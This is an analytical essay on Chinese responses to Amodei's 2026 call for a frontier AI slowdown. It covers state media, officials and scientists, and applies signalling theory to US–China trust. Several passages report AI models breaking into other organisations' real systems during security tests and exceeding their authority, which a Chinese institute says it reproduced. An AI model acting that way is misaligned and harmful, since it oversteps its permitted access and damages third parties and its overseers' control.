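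Hu translated "pacing" as 定速, "setting the speed", rather than 减速, "slowing down", and took it to mean that Americans would set the rhythm and everyone else would follow. This reading has some basis, because Amodei did want American companies to slow down without losing their lead. Hu also cited threatening remarks by other Americans. By his account, a CIA deputy director had called Chinese AI companies legitimate targets for spying, and a former White House official at a Washington think tank had discussed military strikes on Chinese data centres. Hu treated these remarks and Amodei's essay as parts of one American campaign.

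The next afternoon, Hu Xijin (2026) wrote in *阿莫迪要让AI前沿减速成为束缚中国AI发展的牢笼* ("Amodei wants to turn the frontier slowdown into a cage for China's AI") that he now believed Amodei did want to remove risks by slowing the frontier, which he had denied the night before. He addressed this concession to people in technology circles who had followed Amodei's reasoning and saw the slowdown as a way to protect humanity, and he called them friends whom he respected. Hu doesn't name them, but he evidently thought there were enough of them to need an answer. His reply is rare public evidence of the sympathy that Zhuang found mostly in private.

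Hu then wrote that Amodei had "undoubtedly" continued his enmity towards China and wanted the slowdown to serve also as a cage for the country, which Hu called killing two birds with one stone. The *Global Times* commentary had promised to expose what lay beneath the surface of the essay, but Hu more accurately found the aim of restraining China open and strongly stated. He also came close to an explanation that the Fudan analysts passed over, that Amodei fears both advanced AI and the Chinese Communist Party. But he attributed the fear of the party to enmity and commercial rivalry, and never told his readers what Amodei thinks the party would do with powerful AI.

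Along with the insults, Hu made a serious argument that geopolitics is still the larger force and AI develops within it. Whatever Amodei intends, he argued, Washington will decide how to use a slowdown and will use it against China. Amodei expects AI to become powerful enough to decide the contest between states. If that happens within a few years, a government that looked only at the geopolitics of the slowdown would have missed the larger danger, but if it takes decades, Hu's suspicion is the more practical guide.

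Hu acknowledged the danger. He knew several people who used OpenClaw, an AI agent nicknamed "the lobster", or were about to, and nearly all of them kept it on a separate computer to protect their bank passwords. But he thought the serious risks lay in the laboratories of Anthropic and OpenAI. He called the suggestion that Chinese open-source models might be more likely to get out of control "pure nonsense". He gave no reason, though the suggestion deserves an answer because people who download a model can change it and remove its safeguards.

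By the end of the column, Hu was writing about the dark things in Amodei's heart and the need to stay on guard, and no longer mentioned his concession that Amodei was partly sincere. An obvious next step from that concession would be to ask whether China should accept a slowdown that came without the chip controls, but Hu never did.

### The experts of 14 and 16 September

Later on the 14th, the *Global Times* published an article mainly about Washington. In *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, Chen (2026) argued that declaring a winner in the AI race would clearly not make the technology's shared risks disappear. She cited disclosures by American companies as evidence. Anthropic had reported four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems during security tests, and OpenAI had announced that GPT-6 Astra had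 reached the company's "critical" threshold for cyber capabilities.

Chen quoted Xin Qiang of Fudan, who argued that American officials were afraid to slow down or regulate because China might catch up, and that efforts to contain China were pushing safety aside. Many Western safety advocates make the same complaint. Xin also warned against using governance to lock in existing advantages. That criticism applies to Amodei, who wanted any slowdown to preserve America's lead, but someone could agree with it and still think his fears are justified.

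Two days later, the experts quoted in the paper were less generous. Qi quoted Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, who predicted that no company would actually slow down because each wanted the others to stop while it kept going. Li Yong, of a trade association, described talk of runaway AI as a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming lead. Zhou Mi, of a trade research academy, thought Americans expected other countries to treat the United States as it would treat them.

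Ma's prediction is the most useful of the three because events could prove it wrong, for example if American laboratories visibly slowed down while China did not. The article's larger claim, that both American camps want to contain China, is much harder to test. Both camps want to keep the lead, as Qi's quotations from them confirm, but it would matter to China which one won, since only one is asking for talks about a joint slowdown.

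On 18 September, Global Times reporters published what they called an investigation, *GT Economic Investigates* (2026). They agreed that some safety concerns were legitimate, but concluded that the executives wanted to keep their hold on the market. Their best evidence was that the executives' companies were still adding computing power and preparing new models. This is a fair objection to an executive who says that laboratories must slow down, though he had said so only a few days earlier.

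### Who was harshest, and about what

| Date | Voice | Treatment of the essay | View of AI risk | Main target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 September | *Global Times* commentary | Lists the restrictions correctly; wrongly claims that China would have no part in governance | Real and shared | Chip controls and "hegemony" |
| 13 September | Hu Xijin, first column | Overstates the warning about self-improving AI | Real, mainly in America | American AI in general |
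| 14 September | *Global Times* report | Quotes the plan to widen the lead; drops "autocratic" | Long-term risks deserve attention, in Liu's view | Amodei's commercial motives |
| 14 September | Foreign ministry | Does not quote it | No assessment | "Threat narratives" |
| 14 September | Hu Xijin, second column | Lists the restrictions correctly | Real and urgent | Amodei himself |
| 14 September | Chen | Relies on a fair Reuters summary | Real and shared | Washington's wish to win |
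| 16 September | Qi | Mentions both the safety plea and the controls | An excuse, in Li's view | Both American camps |
| 18 September | Global Times | Treats the call as a commercial move | Legitimate concerns exist | The three companies |

The commerce ministry isn't in the table because it does not seem to have answered the essay at all.

The people with the least authority were the most personal. A retired editor made the remark about Amodei's dark heart, while Guo's answer of 14 September did not name Amodei or mention chips. Nothing in these texts shows that anyone planned this difference, though it would certainly suit Beijing to have the media express public anger while diplomats stay polite. The difference may come from their jobs, since spokespeople usually give short answers and columnists need to keep their readers.

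Most of the writers accepted that AI is dangerous, though several mainly used the danger to criticise the United States. They were also right that Amodei wanted chip controls, since he openly asked for them. They told readers about his stock-market plans and his Chinese competitors, but almost nothing about his fear that AI could make a dictatorship permanent. Without that reason for the controls, greed and hostility were the most likely explanations left.

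### The door to talks

Guo spoke ten days before Trump and Xi were due to meet on 24 September, with AI governance on the agenda. The Straits Times also carried a report that the two governments planned to discuss frontier AI safety in mid-September. Guo's reply was compatible with both meetings, since he called on all parties to work together to make AI open, inclusive and beneficial, and objected to confrontation on the grounds that it would disrupt global governance.

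The ministry had been using such inviting language for months. Zhao (2026) reported in *China calls for open, inclusive AI development amid concerns over bloc confrontation* that on 5 June Mao Ning had called for dialogue and cooperation and said that AI should not become a field of confrontation between major powers. Guo's words show that the essay had not changed the ministry's line. They are weak evidence that Beijing wanted a deal on slowing down, because repeating a familiar formula required no concession.

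The commerce ministry's statement is better evidence of interest in talks, since it named a specific government dialogue and tied it to the risks of AI. Castillo and Chan add that the head of the Ministry of State Security had recently called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. His word for security was presumably *anquan*, which can also mean safety, so he may have been thinking of foreign spies as much as of AI escaping human control.

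These officials wanted to talk to the US government, which controls the chips and can sign an agreement. None of them proposed talks with Anthropic. Guo's silence on the slowdown was useful for that purpose, because rejecting the idea would have left Chinese negotiators with one less subject to bargain over, and welcoming it would have looked like accepting a plan designed to keep China behind.

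## What do Chinese experts who share the concern about AI risk say?

Seven weeks before the *Global Times* attacked Amodei's call for a slowdown, the website of *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theory journal, published Zhong Yan's *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026), roughly "Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?" Most of its arguments are ones that Western safety campaigners also make. Zhong opens by saying that what people have long worried about has finally happened, referring to the OpenAI models that had broken into Hugging Face. He compares them to a student who climbs out of an exam and searches the teacher's office for the answers. Zhong then explains why a machine with a single harmless goal could still do enormous damage, and cites Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that AI escapes human control completely. The article includes Yann LeCun's sceptical view, but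 Zhong concludes that more and more people see loss of control as a real risk.

Zhong then blames the United States, arguing that its market-led approach pays too little attention to safety, and closes by objecting to countries that stretch the idea of national security. A Chinese writer can therefore accept nearly everything Western advocates say about the technology and still use it to criticize the United States. If such a writer rejects a proposal from Anthropic, we can infer little about how dangerous they think AI is.

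### What Xi and the security minister mean by risk

Xi Jinping had spoken on the subject a week earlier, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July. According to the official English text (Xi, 2026), he asked "How to get along with thinking machines?" and called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response so that AI stays "always under human control". In the next sentence he asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" and placing one country's security above that of others.

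The Chinese version refers explicitly to "loss of control" (失控), a phrase missing from the English version of Xi's passage on risk. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, pointed this out in a discussion of the speech in DigiChina's *Forum*, and believed it was the first time Xi had applied the phrase to AI in particular. The usual Chinese term, "controllable" (可控), is vaguer, since it can mean that the party controls a technology or that China doesn't depend on foreigners for it.

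Arcesati still doubted that China's leaders share Western safety researchers' worry about AI systems pursuing goals of their own. Her best evidence that they might share it was Xi's mention of "inherent" risks, which could refer to flaws in the models themselves. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group looked at where AI safety came in the speech. Chinese leaders used to leave it to the end or mention it in passing, she wrote, but it has moved up as Chinese models have approached the frontier. She could not say whether the change was strategic or opportunistic.

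In an article of 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called for a system to manage AI risks. Caixin's *国安部长陈一新撰文谈人工智能治理* (2026) links the call to the national security programme in China's new five-year plan, so it was probably not a reply to Amodei.

In *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), the Chinese financial site JRJ listed the six AI risks that China's minister of state security had in mind: political subversion with deepfakes, automated hacking, espionage, the monopolising of technology, disruption of social order, and a change in how wars are fought. Loss of control isn't among them. His closest concerns are that outsiders could take over agents such as "the lobster", and who is responsible when a system makes decisions automatically.

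The fourth risk listed by Chen Yixin, the head of Chinese intelligence, is that countries with an advantage in computing power use "national security" as a reason to restrict technology sales to others. He therefore counts American export controls among the dangers of AI. A US negotiator who met him to discuss "AI risk" might not realize at first that they had different risks in mind.

### The scientists

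Several leading Chinese scientists have worried about risks from AI for years. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a post based largely on Chinese-language speeches and papers, describes the views of three of them.

Huang Tiejun chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a state-backed laboratory. In 2015 he wrote about a future "superbrain" that would surpass the human brain and improve itself, and admitted that he didn't know whether people would meet angels or devils. He also co-wrote a 2021 paper on the dangers of artificial general intelligence, apparently the same one that Gao Wen co-wrote. It traced the risk to models that nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and machines that might become uncontrollable. In 2023 he signed the Future of Life Institute's call for a six-month pause.

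By mid-2025 Huang preferred to speed up defences, though he did not disown the pause letter. He argued that when a spear is too sharp, the answer is to build stronger shields, not to blunt the spear. Logogram is sympathetic to him but finds his ideas on how to make AI safe rather confused, and notes that BAAI has produced little research on such defences.

Zhou Bowen, who runs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, proposed a "45-degree law", which holds that safety and capability should advance together, so that a graph of one against the other climbs at 45 degrees. His laboratory does some of the best Chinese work on testing models for dangerous capabilities. This work is better evidence of concern than a speech because it takes researchers and computing time.

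Zhang Bo of Tsinghua, one of the founders of AI research in China, told a conference in 2022 that people had expected to lose control of robots only once the machines were about as clever as humans. Instead, he said, "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary." He was talking about the unpredictability of neural networks, and his main worry then was deepfake fraud, not extinction. Zhang is also chief scientist of RealAI, a company that sells protection for AI systems. This commercial interest is a reason to check his claims, but they could easily be right.

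Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the UN Security Council in July 2023 that AI could cause human extinction. At a Chinese panel in 2024, which ChinaTalk translated, the computer scientist Zhang Hongjiang said he had heard that 95% of research spending on nuclear plant equipment goes into safety. He asked whether AI developers should spend 10 or 15% of their research budgets on safety, since their technology might also end humanity.

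The most concrete recent warning comes from a less famous expert, Hu Naying, who works on safety governance at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research body. In *AI越界警示* (Hu Naying, 2026), published in October by a Xinhua newspaper, she reported that CAICT had tried to reproduce the American incidents and that some frontier models did exceed their authority and attack real systems under certain test conditions. She did not name the models. She thought the incidents were too few to prove that AI was generally out of control, and that they certainly didn't show it was conscious. But she also thought that safety was falling behind capability and that there was still time to act before the problem spread.

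She proposes engineering remedies, nearly all of which would fit in one of Anthropic's own safety documents. She argues that writing "do not go online" in a prompt is no substitute for disconnecting the network. She also thinks that agents handling money or factory equipment should need a human's confirmation, and that highly autonomous models should go through independent tests before release. She wants countries to share test methods and explore joint evaluations, and she mentions British and American testing without criticizing American motives.

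### A network for foreigners and a framework for officials

In February 2025 a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which describes itself as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) draws on dozens of interviews to explain what the association is. Its members include Tsinghua, BAAI, CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Its most prominent figures are Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister.

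CnAISDA's main job was to represent China in international discussions. It did not test models itself, though some of its members did. Singer and colleagues believed that the experts behind it were genuinely worried about catastrophe, and saw its creation as a victory for people who had warned of one for years. They were less sure that the government shared this worry, and suspected it had backed the network mostly to secure China a place in international discussions. The network's names suggest a similar difference between its audiences, since the English name puts safety before development and the Chinese name (中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络) puts development first.

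Domestic policy has advanced further through standards. In September 2025, two bodies under the internet regulator released version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, with contributors from leading laboratories and from companies such as Alibaba and Huawei. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes nearly 30 risks, from political content to job losses. The new version warns that extremists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and that people could lose control of advanced systems. It proposes "circuit breakers" and a "one-click control" for extreme situations, and says humans should keep the final decision at critical stages.

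The framework also warns that open-source models make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones, and that flaws in a popular base model can spread to everything built on it. A year later Hu Xijin dismissed a related worry about Chinese open-source models as nonsense, although experts working under China's regulator had already taken at least part of it seriously. Their proposed remedy amounted to better assessment of how flaws spread, which Sheehan and Singer found thin.

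None of this is binding yet. But the first version of the framework, from 2024, led to a draft plan for technical standards within four months, and some standards for labelling AI-generated content took effect the following year. Chinese regulators have long cared about labelling because they want to control what people read. A binding standard on loss of control would be much stronger evidence that they now worry about that risk too.

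### Working with Western scientists

The statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety best show what Chinese and Western scientists are willing to sign together. In Beijing in March 2024, participants including Bengio, Yao and Xue agreed on red lines. For example, no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, help design weapons of mass destruction, or systematically deceive its developers. That September in Venice, participants asked states to prepare jointly for AI emergencies and to require developers to show that their most powerful models are safe. A third statement, from Shanghai in July 2025, focused on keeping advanced systems under human control.

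None of these statements names a country as a threat or takes a position on chip controls. The Beijing red line on self-improvement covers much the same danger as the "speed limit" on self-improving AI that Amodei proposed in November. Prominent Chinese experts will evidently sign demands like his when no embargo is attached. The extent of this agreement is hard to judge, because the participants choose to take part, cannot commit their governments, and avoid the subjects on which they are most likely to disagree.

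At the Paris summit where CnAISDA made its debut, Fu Ying said that bad relations between the United States and China were getting in the way of managing AI's risks together. She also defended open-source models on the grounds that outsiders can inspect them, and Bengio objected that criminals can use them too. Both made reasonable arguments about safety, and neither needed to question the other's motives.

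At a forum in Hong Kong that November, experts including Tsinghua's Sun Chenghao thought limits on military AI and agreement on global governance could help the two countries talk, according to The Star's *Why US should adopt ‘Chinese approach’ in AI* (2025).

Export controls come up far more in the political texts than in the scientific ones. Xi alluded to them and Chen Yixin listed them as a risk, but they are absent from Hu Naying's article and from Logogram's account of Huang, Zhou and Zhang Bo. Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US' lead is widening* (2026) reported that in January 2026 executives from Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu said China had only a slim chance of catching up and partly blamed the chip restrictions. One analyst suspected that they were really lobbying Beijing for permission to buy American chips. The scientists' silence doesn't mean they accept the controls, since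 they may have no strong view or may consider chips a matter for diplomats.

### "Development is paramount"

On 2 December 2026 some of the same experts appeared at another forum in Hong Kong, which Tsinghua hosted with two other universities. Two days earlier Amodei and Sam Altman had published new essays about the pace of AI, and both said their companies had slowed down. Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. In September the *Global Times*'s analyst had predicted that no company would slow down.

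Gao Wen was not persuaded by US calls to slow AI research. "Development is paramount," he said, in remarks reported by the South China Morning Post and relayed in *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026). *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him at greater length, including his view that China should not hinder AI "simply because of one concern or another". Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace, rather than powerful people with vested interests. He compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules have never stopped engineers from building better aircraft.

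The people described as "Chinese leaders" are a panel of well-connected advisers, and they are more open to restrictions than the headlines suggest. Gao would restrict systems that could go beyond their original design or rewrite their own goals, which is close to the 2021 paper's warning. Gong asked for mandatory reporting of AI incidents. About 400 scientists, including Hinton and Bengio, had called in October for an international body to coordinate such reports for AI systems capable of cyberattacks, according to Caixin's *对话龚克* (2026), an interview with Gong.

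Xue Lan, who moderated Gao's panel, warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits they have set for it. If he is right, Gao's rule is hard to apply, because a regulator can't restrict only the dangerous systems if nobody can reliably identify them until something goes wrong. That is one of the better arguments for slowing down everything at the frontier, though Xue isn't reported to have drawn that conclusion. The aviation comparison is weak for the same reason, since engineers know fairly well why aircraft crash, unlike with AI, and the authorities can ground a type that fails.

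By contrast, in September a group of Chinese researchers from leading universities and technology companies published "The Last AI Built by Humans", a five-stage plan for AI that improves without human intervention, according to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* (2026). It's unclear whether Gao's restrictions would apply to these researchers.

These views don't seem to depend on what Western advocates say about China. Gong's remark about vested interests is clearly aimed at the advocates themselves, but he would presumably have made it about any chief executive. Gao's argument, as reported, doesn't mention hostility, containment or chips, and he could have given the same speech if Amodei had never criticized the Communist Party.

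The preference for development over a slowdown also predates the quarrel. By mid-2025, when Amodei wasn't asking for a slowdown, Huang Tiejun had already chosen stronger defenses over one. Sheehan and Singer observed that October that Beijing gave development more weight than risk in both its statements and its actions. Gong told Caixin in October 2026 that failing to develop was the greatest *lack* of safety, a familiar idea in China, where officials have long treated growth as the condition for everything else. Eric Xu of Huawei gave a different reason in September. He said that Chinese laboratories could not yet perceive the risks that American ones were reporting and should build faster, as Stan (2026) recounts in *‘Speed up their pace’*. Xu has a commercial interest, since Huawei sells the chips they would use, but a country that is behind also has reason to dislike a freeze, even one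 proposed politely.

So Amodei probably would not have changed Gao's mind by being friendlier toward China. But he might have made things easier for people like Xue, who seem closer to the Western concern about AI risk and have to argue for it among colleagues like Gao.

Even the panellists who rejected a slowdown wanted to work with Washington. They saw an opportunity in the official dialogue on AI risks and the incident channel that the two governments had announced in September. Gong proposed starting with a shared definition of an AI accident and a list of incidents that each side must report. This would show each country the other's failures without either having to admit that the other was right about the pace of AI. Kanchwala adds that the current status of the dialogue and the channel is unclear.

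### Is the safety talk meant for foreigners?

Some Western observers suspect that Chinese officials and scientists talk about AI safety mainly to impress foreigners, or to persuade Americans to slow down. CnAISDA's launch in Paris and its lack of a testing role at home are some evidence for this. In the DigiChina discussion, Xiaomeng Lu argued that China's leaders have more reason to show they share the world's worries as Chinese companies look for customers abroad. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, thought much of what Beijing presented in Shanghai was aimed at poorer countries and hardly at Washington.

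The suspicion that these warnings are meant to deceive foreigners fits poorly with the rest of the record. Logogram points out that most of the scientists' warnings were in Chinese, often in speeches to all-Chinese audiences, and that nobody promoted them abroad, which would be a very ineffective way to deceive foreigners. Regulators released Framework 2.0 during China's annual Cybersecurity Week and took a different initiative to the UN General Assembly a week later. The framework did come with an official English translation, but Hong Yanqing, a Beijing law professor, described it to Chinese readers as the document that brought existential risks from AI into policy.

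Experts who warn about AI risk in Chinese are not necessarily sincere. Scientists in China also want funding, official favour and a reputation for foresight, and Logogram allows that some may have taken up AI safety to join a worldwide club of visionaries. Zhong Yan's article was written for a domestic audience but still served partly to criticise the United States. The Chinese-language record does show that ordinary readers and junior officials have been hearing about loss of control from people they have reason to respect. Even if the warnings began as a show for foreigners, many Chinese people have probably taken them seriously by now.

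Coverage of the December forum is a small example of how little the theory explains. Xinhua reported the hosts' speeches, including one by Harry Shum of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, who said the question about AI had moved from what it can do to what it should do. The *People's Daily* overseas edition, as reprinted in Legal Daily's *“2026人工智能合作与治理国际论坛”在香港举行* (2026), wrote about legal frameworks and education. Neither mentioned Gao's rejection of a slowdown. An English-language newspaper reported it, so foreigners read that development came first, while readers of the Chinese state press read the speeches about responsibility.

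## When should a rival's offer of cooperation be believed?

Hu Xijin thinks Amodei wants a slowdown partly to contain China, and some Westerners think Chinese officials talk about safety to make Americans slow down. Neither side can observe the other's motives, and someone who wanted only the other country to stop would say much the same things as someone who wanted both to stop. Economists and political scientists call this problem signalling and have studied it for more than sixty years, mostly using examples of job applicants, armies and nuclear weapons.

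### Cheap talk

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling, an American economist who studied Cold War bargaining, distinguished talk from moves. A move requires the player to give something up, take a risk or accept fewer choices afterwards, so it gives the other side evidence that talk can't. "Talk can be cheap, when moves are not," he wrote. "Cheap talk" now means a message that the sender gives up nothing to send, so an insincere sender can send it as easily as a sincere one.

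Cheap talk can still be useful, depending on what the two sides want, a point that lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare credit to Schelling. If both sides want the same outcome, the sender has no reason to lie and the listener can believe what they say. If one side's gain is always the other's loss, the listener learns nothing. Sobel and Crawford (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that a sender whose interests differ somewhat from the listener's can credibly give only a rough answer, which gets rougher as their interests move apart.

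Suppose the danger from advanced AI is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. A Chinese official wants precautions to match the danger, while an American advocate, who knows the number, wants China's precautions to be 0.1 stronger. If the official believed exact figures, the advocate would add 0.1, so the official can't believe them. In the simplest version of Crawford and Sobel's model, the advocate can credibly say only whether the danger is above or below 0.3. The official then sets precautions at the middle of the reported range, which is 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". An advocate who sees a danger of exactly 0.3 wants precautions of 0.4, which is equally far from both responses. At any lower danger the advocate prefers the response to "low", and at any higher danger the response to "high", so lying never helps. If the advocate wanted precautions at least 0.25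 stronger than the official did, the official should ignore the advocate.

This may help explain why so many Chinese readers accept Amodei's warnings about the technology but distrust his proposals. Both countries would suffer if AI escaped human control, so these readers have some reason to believe a warning even if he gives up nothing by making it. The two countries disagree much more about which of them should slow down, so readers have less reason to believe what he says about that.

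In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), the American political scientist Robert Jervis drew a related distinction between signals and indices. A signal is a statement or act whose meaning depends on convention, so a deceiver can send one too. An index is something observers believe a deceiver can't easily fake, because it follows from what the other side really wants or can do. A call for a joint slowdown is a signal, while the number of chips a company installs is closer to an index. But a company that knows its chips are being counted may try to hide some.

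### Why proof of resolve doesn't prove goodwill

A sacrifice makes a message believable only if it would deter an insincere sender. Relative to what each would gain from being believed, an insincere sender must lose more by sending the message than a sincere one would. An honest car dealer can offer a long guarantee because few of the cars will break down. A dealer selling bad cars would go broke on the same offer, so buyers have more reason to trust the guarantee than a friendly sales pitch.

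Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, applied this reasoning to leaders who want a rival to take them seriously. A leader can sink costs, for example by paying to mobilise troops before a crisis comes to a head, or tie hands, by making a public commitment that voters would punish the leader for breaking. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either method. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, pointed out that mobilisation also makes the country more likely to win a war. In his model, which includes that benefit, bluffing is possible.

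These are mostly signals of resolve, which show how much a country is willing to give up to get its way. American chip controls are one example, because they lose American companies sales, and a government that accepts the loss year after year is evidently serious about holding China back. Chinese officials readily believe that, but it doesn't tell them whether the United States would also hold itself back. Like Slantchev's mobilised army, the controls also improve the position of the country that imposes them.

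Andrew Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) deals with the other problem, reassurance, which means showing that one does not seek to exploit the other side. Kydd concluded that trustworthy countries can reassure each other if they will take bigger risks for cooperation than untrustworthy ones will, and applied the idea to Mikhail Gorbachev's policies at the end of the Cold War. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, illustrate his model with these payoffs:

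| Type of country | Both cooperate | Only the other cooperates | Neither cooperates | Only this country cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 2 | 1 | 0 | -1 |
| Hostile | 1 | 2 | 0 | -1 |

A benign country likes mutual cooperation best, while a hostile one would rather take advantage of a partner that cooperates. Neither country knows which type the other is, and "trust" is the probability each assigns to the other being benign.

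If the rival is benign with probability *t*, and benign countries cooperate while hostile ones don't, a benign country can expect a payoff of 2*t* − (1 − *t*), or 3*t* − 1, from cooperating and *t* from holding back. Cooperating is therefore better only when *t* is above one half.

In this game, a country can't earn its rival's trust by publicly burning money. A benign country would gain 2 from being trusted, because the two would then cooperate. A hostile country would also gain 2, because it could then exploit its rival. Both would burn the same amount, so the rival couldn't tell whether it faced a benign country or a hostile one.

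Restraint is a more credible signal of benign intent because only a benign country can gain from it. If the other side also cooperates, restraint leaves a benign country 1 better off and a hostile country 1 worse off, since the hostile country has given up the chance to cheat. If the other side cheats, restraint leaves both types 1 worse off.

In Kydd's model, the countries therefore start with a smaller issue and move on to the main one in a second round. The first step has to be small enough for a benign country to risk and large enough that a hostile one would rather cheat at once than wait for the second round. Kydd argued that two benign countries can always find such a step, though the less they trust each other, the smaller it has to be.

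Gyarmathy and Lukyanov (2026) are less hopeful in *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps*. In their model, groups remember their last encounter, and if it was alarming, well-meaning groups sometimes give something up to reassure the other side. Such messages can prevent unnecessary wars, but they can also entrench a stalemate once violence has begun. The United States and China aren't at war over AI, but their offers to talk come after years of sanctions and accusations.

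### The security dilemma

A country can also frighten others without meaning to. Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) describes how many of the things a state does to protect itself make other states less safe. If those states arm in response, two countries that want only security can become enemies. Charles Glaser's *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997) adds that a rival may conclude from a build-up that the state is "greedy", meaning that it wants to expand for reasons other than its own safety.

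The security dilemma is milder when outsiders can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, but that is hard to do with computing power. An American company could use the same data centre to test a model for dangerous behaviour or to train one that breaks into Chinese networks. Advocates will ask for the same chips whether they want a lead to give safety researchers more time or to dominate China.

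The request for chip controls also has a history unrelated to AI safety. *Structural Realism in a more complex world* (Glaser, 2003) summarised a dispute among American scholars over China. Offensive realists, who think states must assume the worst about each other, wanted to slow China's economic growth and keep its forces inferior. Defensive realists expected less conflict and recommended restraint, including on missile defence. A Chinese scholar who knows this literature will find Amodei's proposal to restrict China's technology familiar, whatever his reasons for it.

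In *Fear factor* (2024), Glaser writes that states are usually advised to deter and weaken a greedy rival, but that the same treatment may make an insecure rival more dangerous. Amodei's policy suits a greedy China. If Chinese leaders are mainly afraid of falling behind, the policy will confirm their fears. If they are both greedy and afraid, which seems quite possible, no simple policy will suit them.

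Glaser argued in 1997 that a state unsure of a rival's motives should not assume the worst, because that leads to policies that are too provocative. An official in Beijing who treats every American proposal as containment makes this mistake, and so does an American who dismisses every Chinese warning about AI as propaganda.

### A worked example

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, gives an idea of how much each kind of message should change a reader's mind. The numbers here are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

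Take a Chinese reader who thinks there is a 0.3 chance that an American advocate wants both countries to slow down, and a 0.7 chance that the advocate wants only China to. For short, call the advocate "sincere" in the first case and "insincere" in the second. If a sincere advocate would send a certain message with probability *s*, and an insincere one with probability *i*, then after receiving it the reader should believe in the advocate's sincerity with probability

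0.3*s* / (0.3*s* + 0.7*i*).

Suppose the reader knows only that the advocate has called for cooperation, and not the advocate's views on chips. Sincere advocates always make such calls, and insincere ones make them nine times in ten because the calls sound good. The probability that the advocate is sincere rises from 0.3 to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.63), or about 0.32, so the reader has learned almost nothing. The table gives the other cases, each starting again from 0.3.

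| What the reader observes | Chance if sincere | Chance if insincere | Belief in sincerity afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bare call for cooperation | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.32 |
| A call joined to chip restrictions on China | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.19 |
| A verified sacrifice of the advocate's own lead | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| A call joined to chip restrictions, if sincere advocates want them just as often | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.30 |

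The strength of a sacrifice as evidence depends only on how much more likely sincere advocates are to make it than insincere ones. Half of sincere advocates never make the sacrifice, but it is still strong evidence of sincerity because insincere advocates are ten times less likely to make it. If an advocate could have made the sacrifice and did not, the reader should lower the estimated probability that the advocate is sincere from 0.3 to about 0.18.

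With the payoffs in Kydd's game, a benign country would risk cooperating only if it put the probability that its rival was also benign above 0.5. In this example, only the sacrifice raises a reader's estimate above that threshold.

People who defend Amodei's combination of threat and offer can accept this arithmetic but dispute one number. They can reply that a sincere advocate would ask for chip controls just as often as an insincere one, because a longer lead allows time for safety work and the Communist Party is dangerous in its own right. Both chances are then 0.9, and the reader's belief stays at 0.3.

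Both figures have some support. Amodei gives exactly these reasons, and Lifland, who wants talks first, would still look for ways to slow China down if they failed. But the Future of Life Institute and PauseAI also want everyone to slow down, and they don't call for an embargo, so sincere advocates don't all behave like Amodei. A reader in Beijing who knows both groups could reasonably choose a number between 0.5 and 0.9. Even if the defenders are entirely right, they have shown only that the restrictions don't make the offer less believable, which gives the reader no new reason to believe it.

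The example is too simple in two ways. It ignores that advocates can change their behaviour once they know how others judge it. If leaving out chip controls made a call for cooperation far more convincing, some insincere advocates would leave them out too, and the omission would soon be weak evidence of sincerity. The example also leaves out Amodei's proposal that both countries slow down while the United States keeps its lead, which a reader could reject even if certain that he is sincere.

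### How people respond to costly signals

Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's model on 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates, at Purdue University. Each player knew whether they were benign or hostile, but knew only the odds that their partner was benign, which were one in three, one in two or two in three. The stakes in the first round ranged from a fifth of those in the second to twice as much. After the first round, players guessed their partner's type, earning 50 cents if they were right, and then played again for up to a dollar.

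The students behaved roughly as Kydd expected. When the first-round stakes were lowest, hostile players often pretended to be friendly, and benign players made less than 60% of all cooperative moves. When the stakes were highest, benign players made nearly 85% of them, but many benign players no longer dared to cooperate. Pairs of benign players did best when the first-round stakes were moderate.

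They still did much worse than Kydd's theory allows, and initial trust mattered a great deal. When the odds of meeting a benign partner were one in three, close to the 0.3 in the worked example, pairs of benign players failed to cooperate 60 to 80% of the time, even at middling stakes. Students playing for a dollar are a poor substitute for ministers, who have advisers and more time to think, but also have much more to lose and aren't told the true odds.

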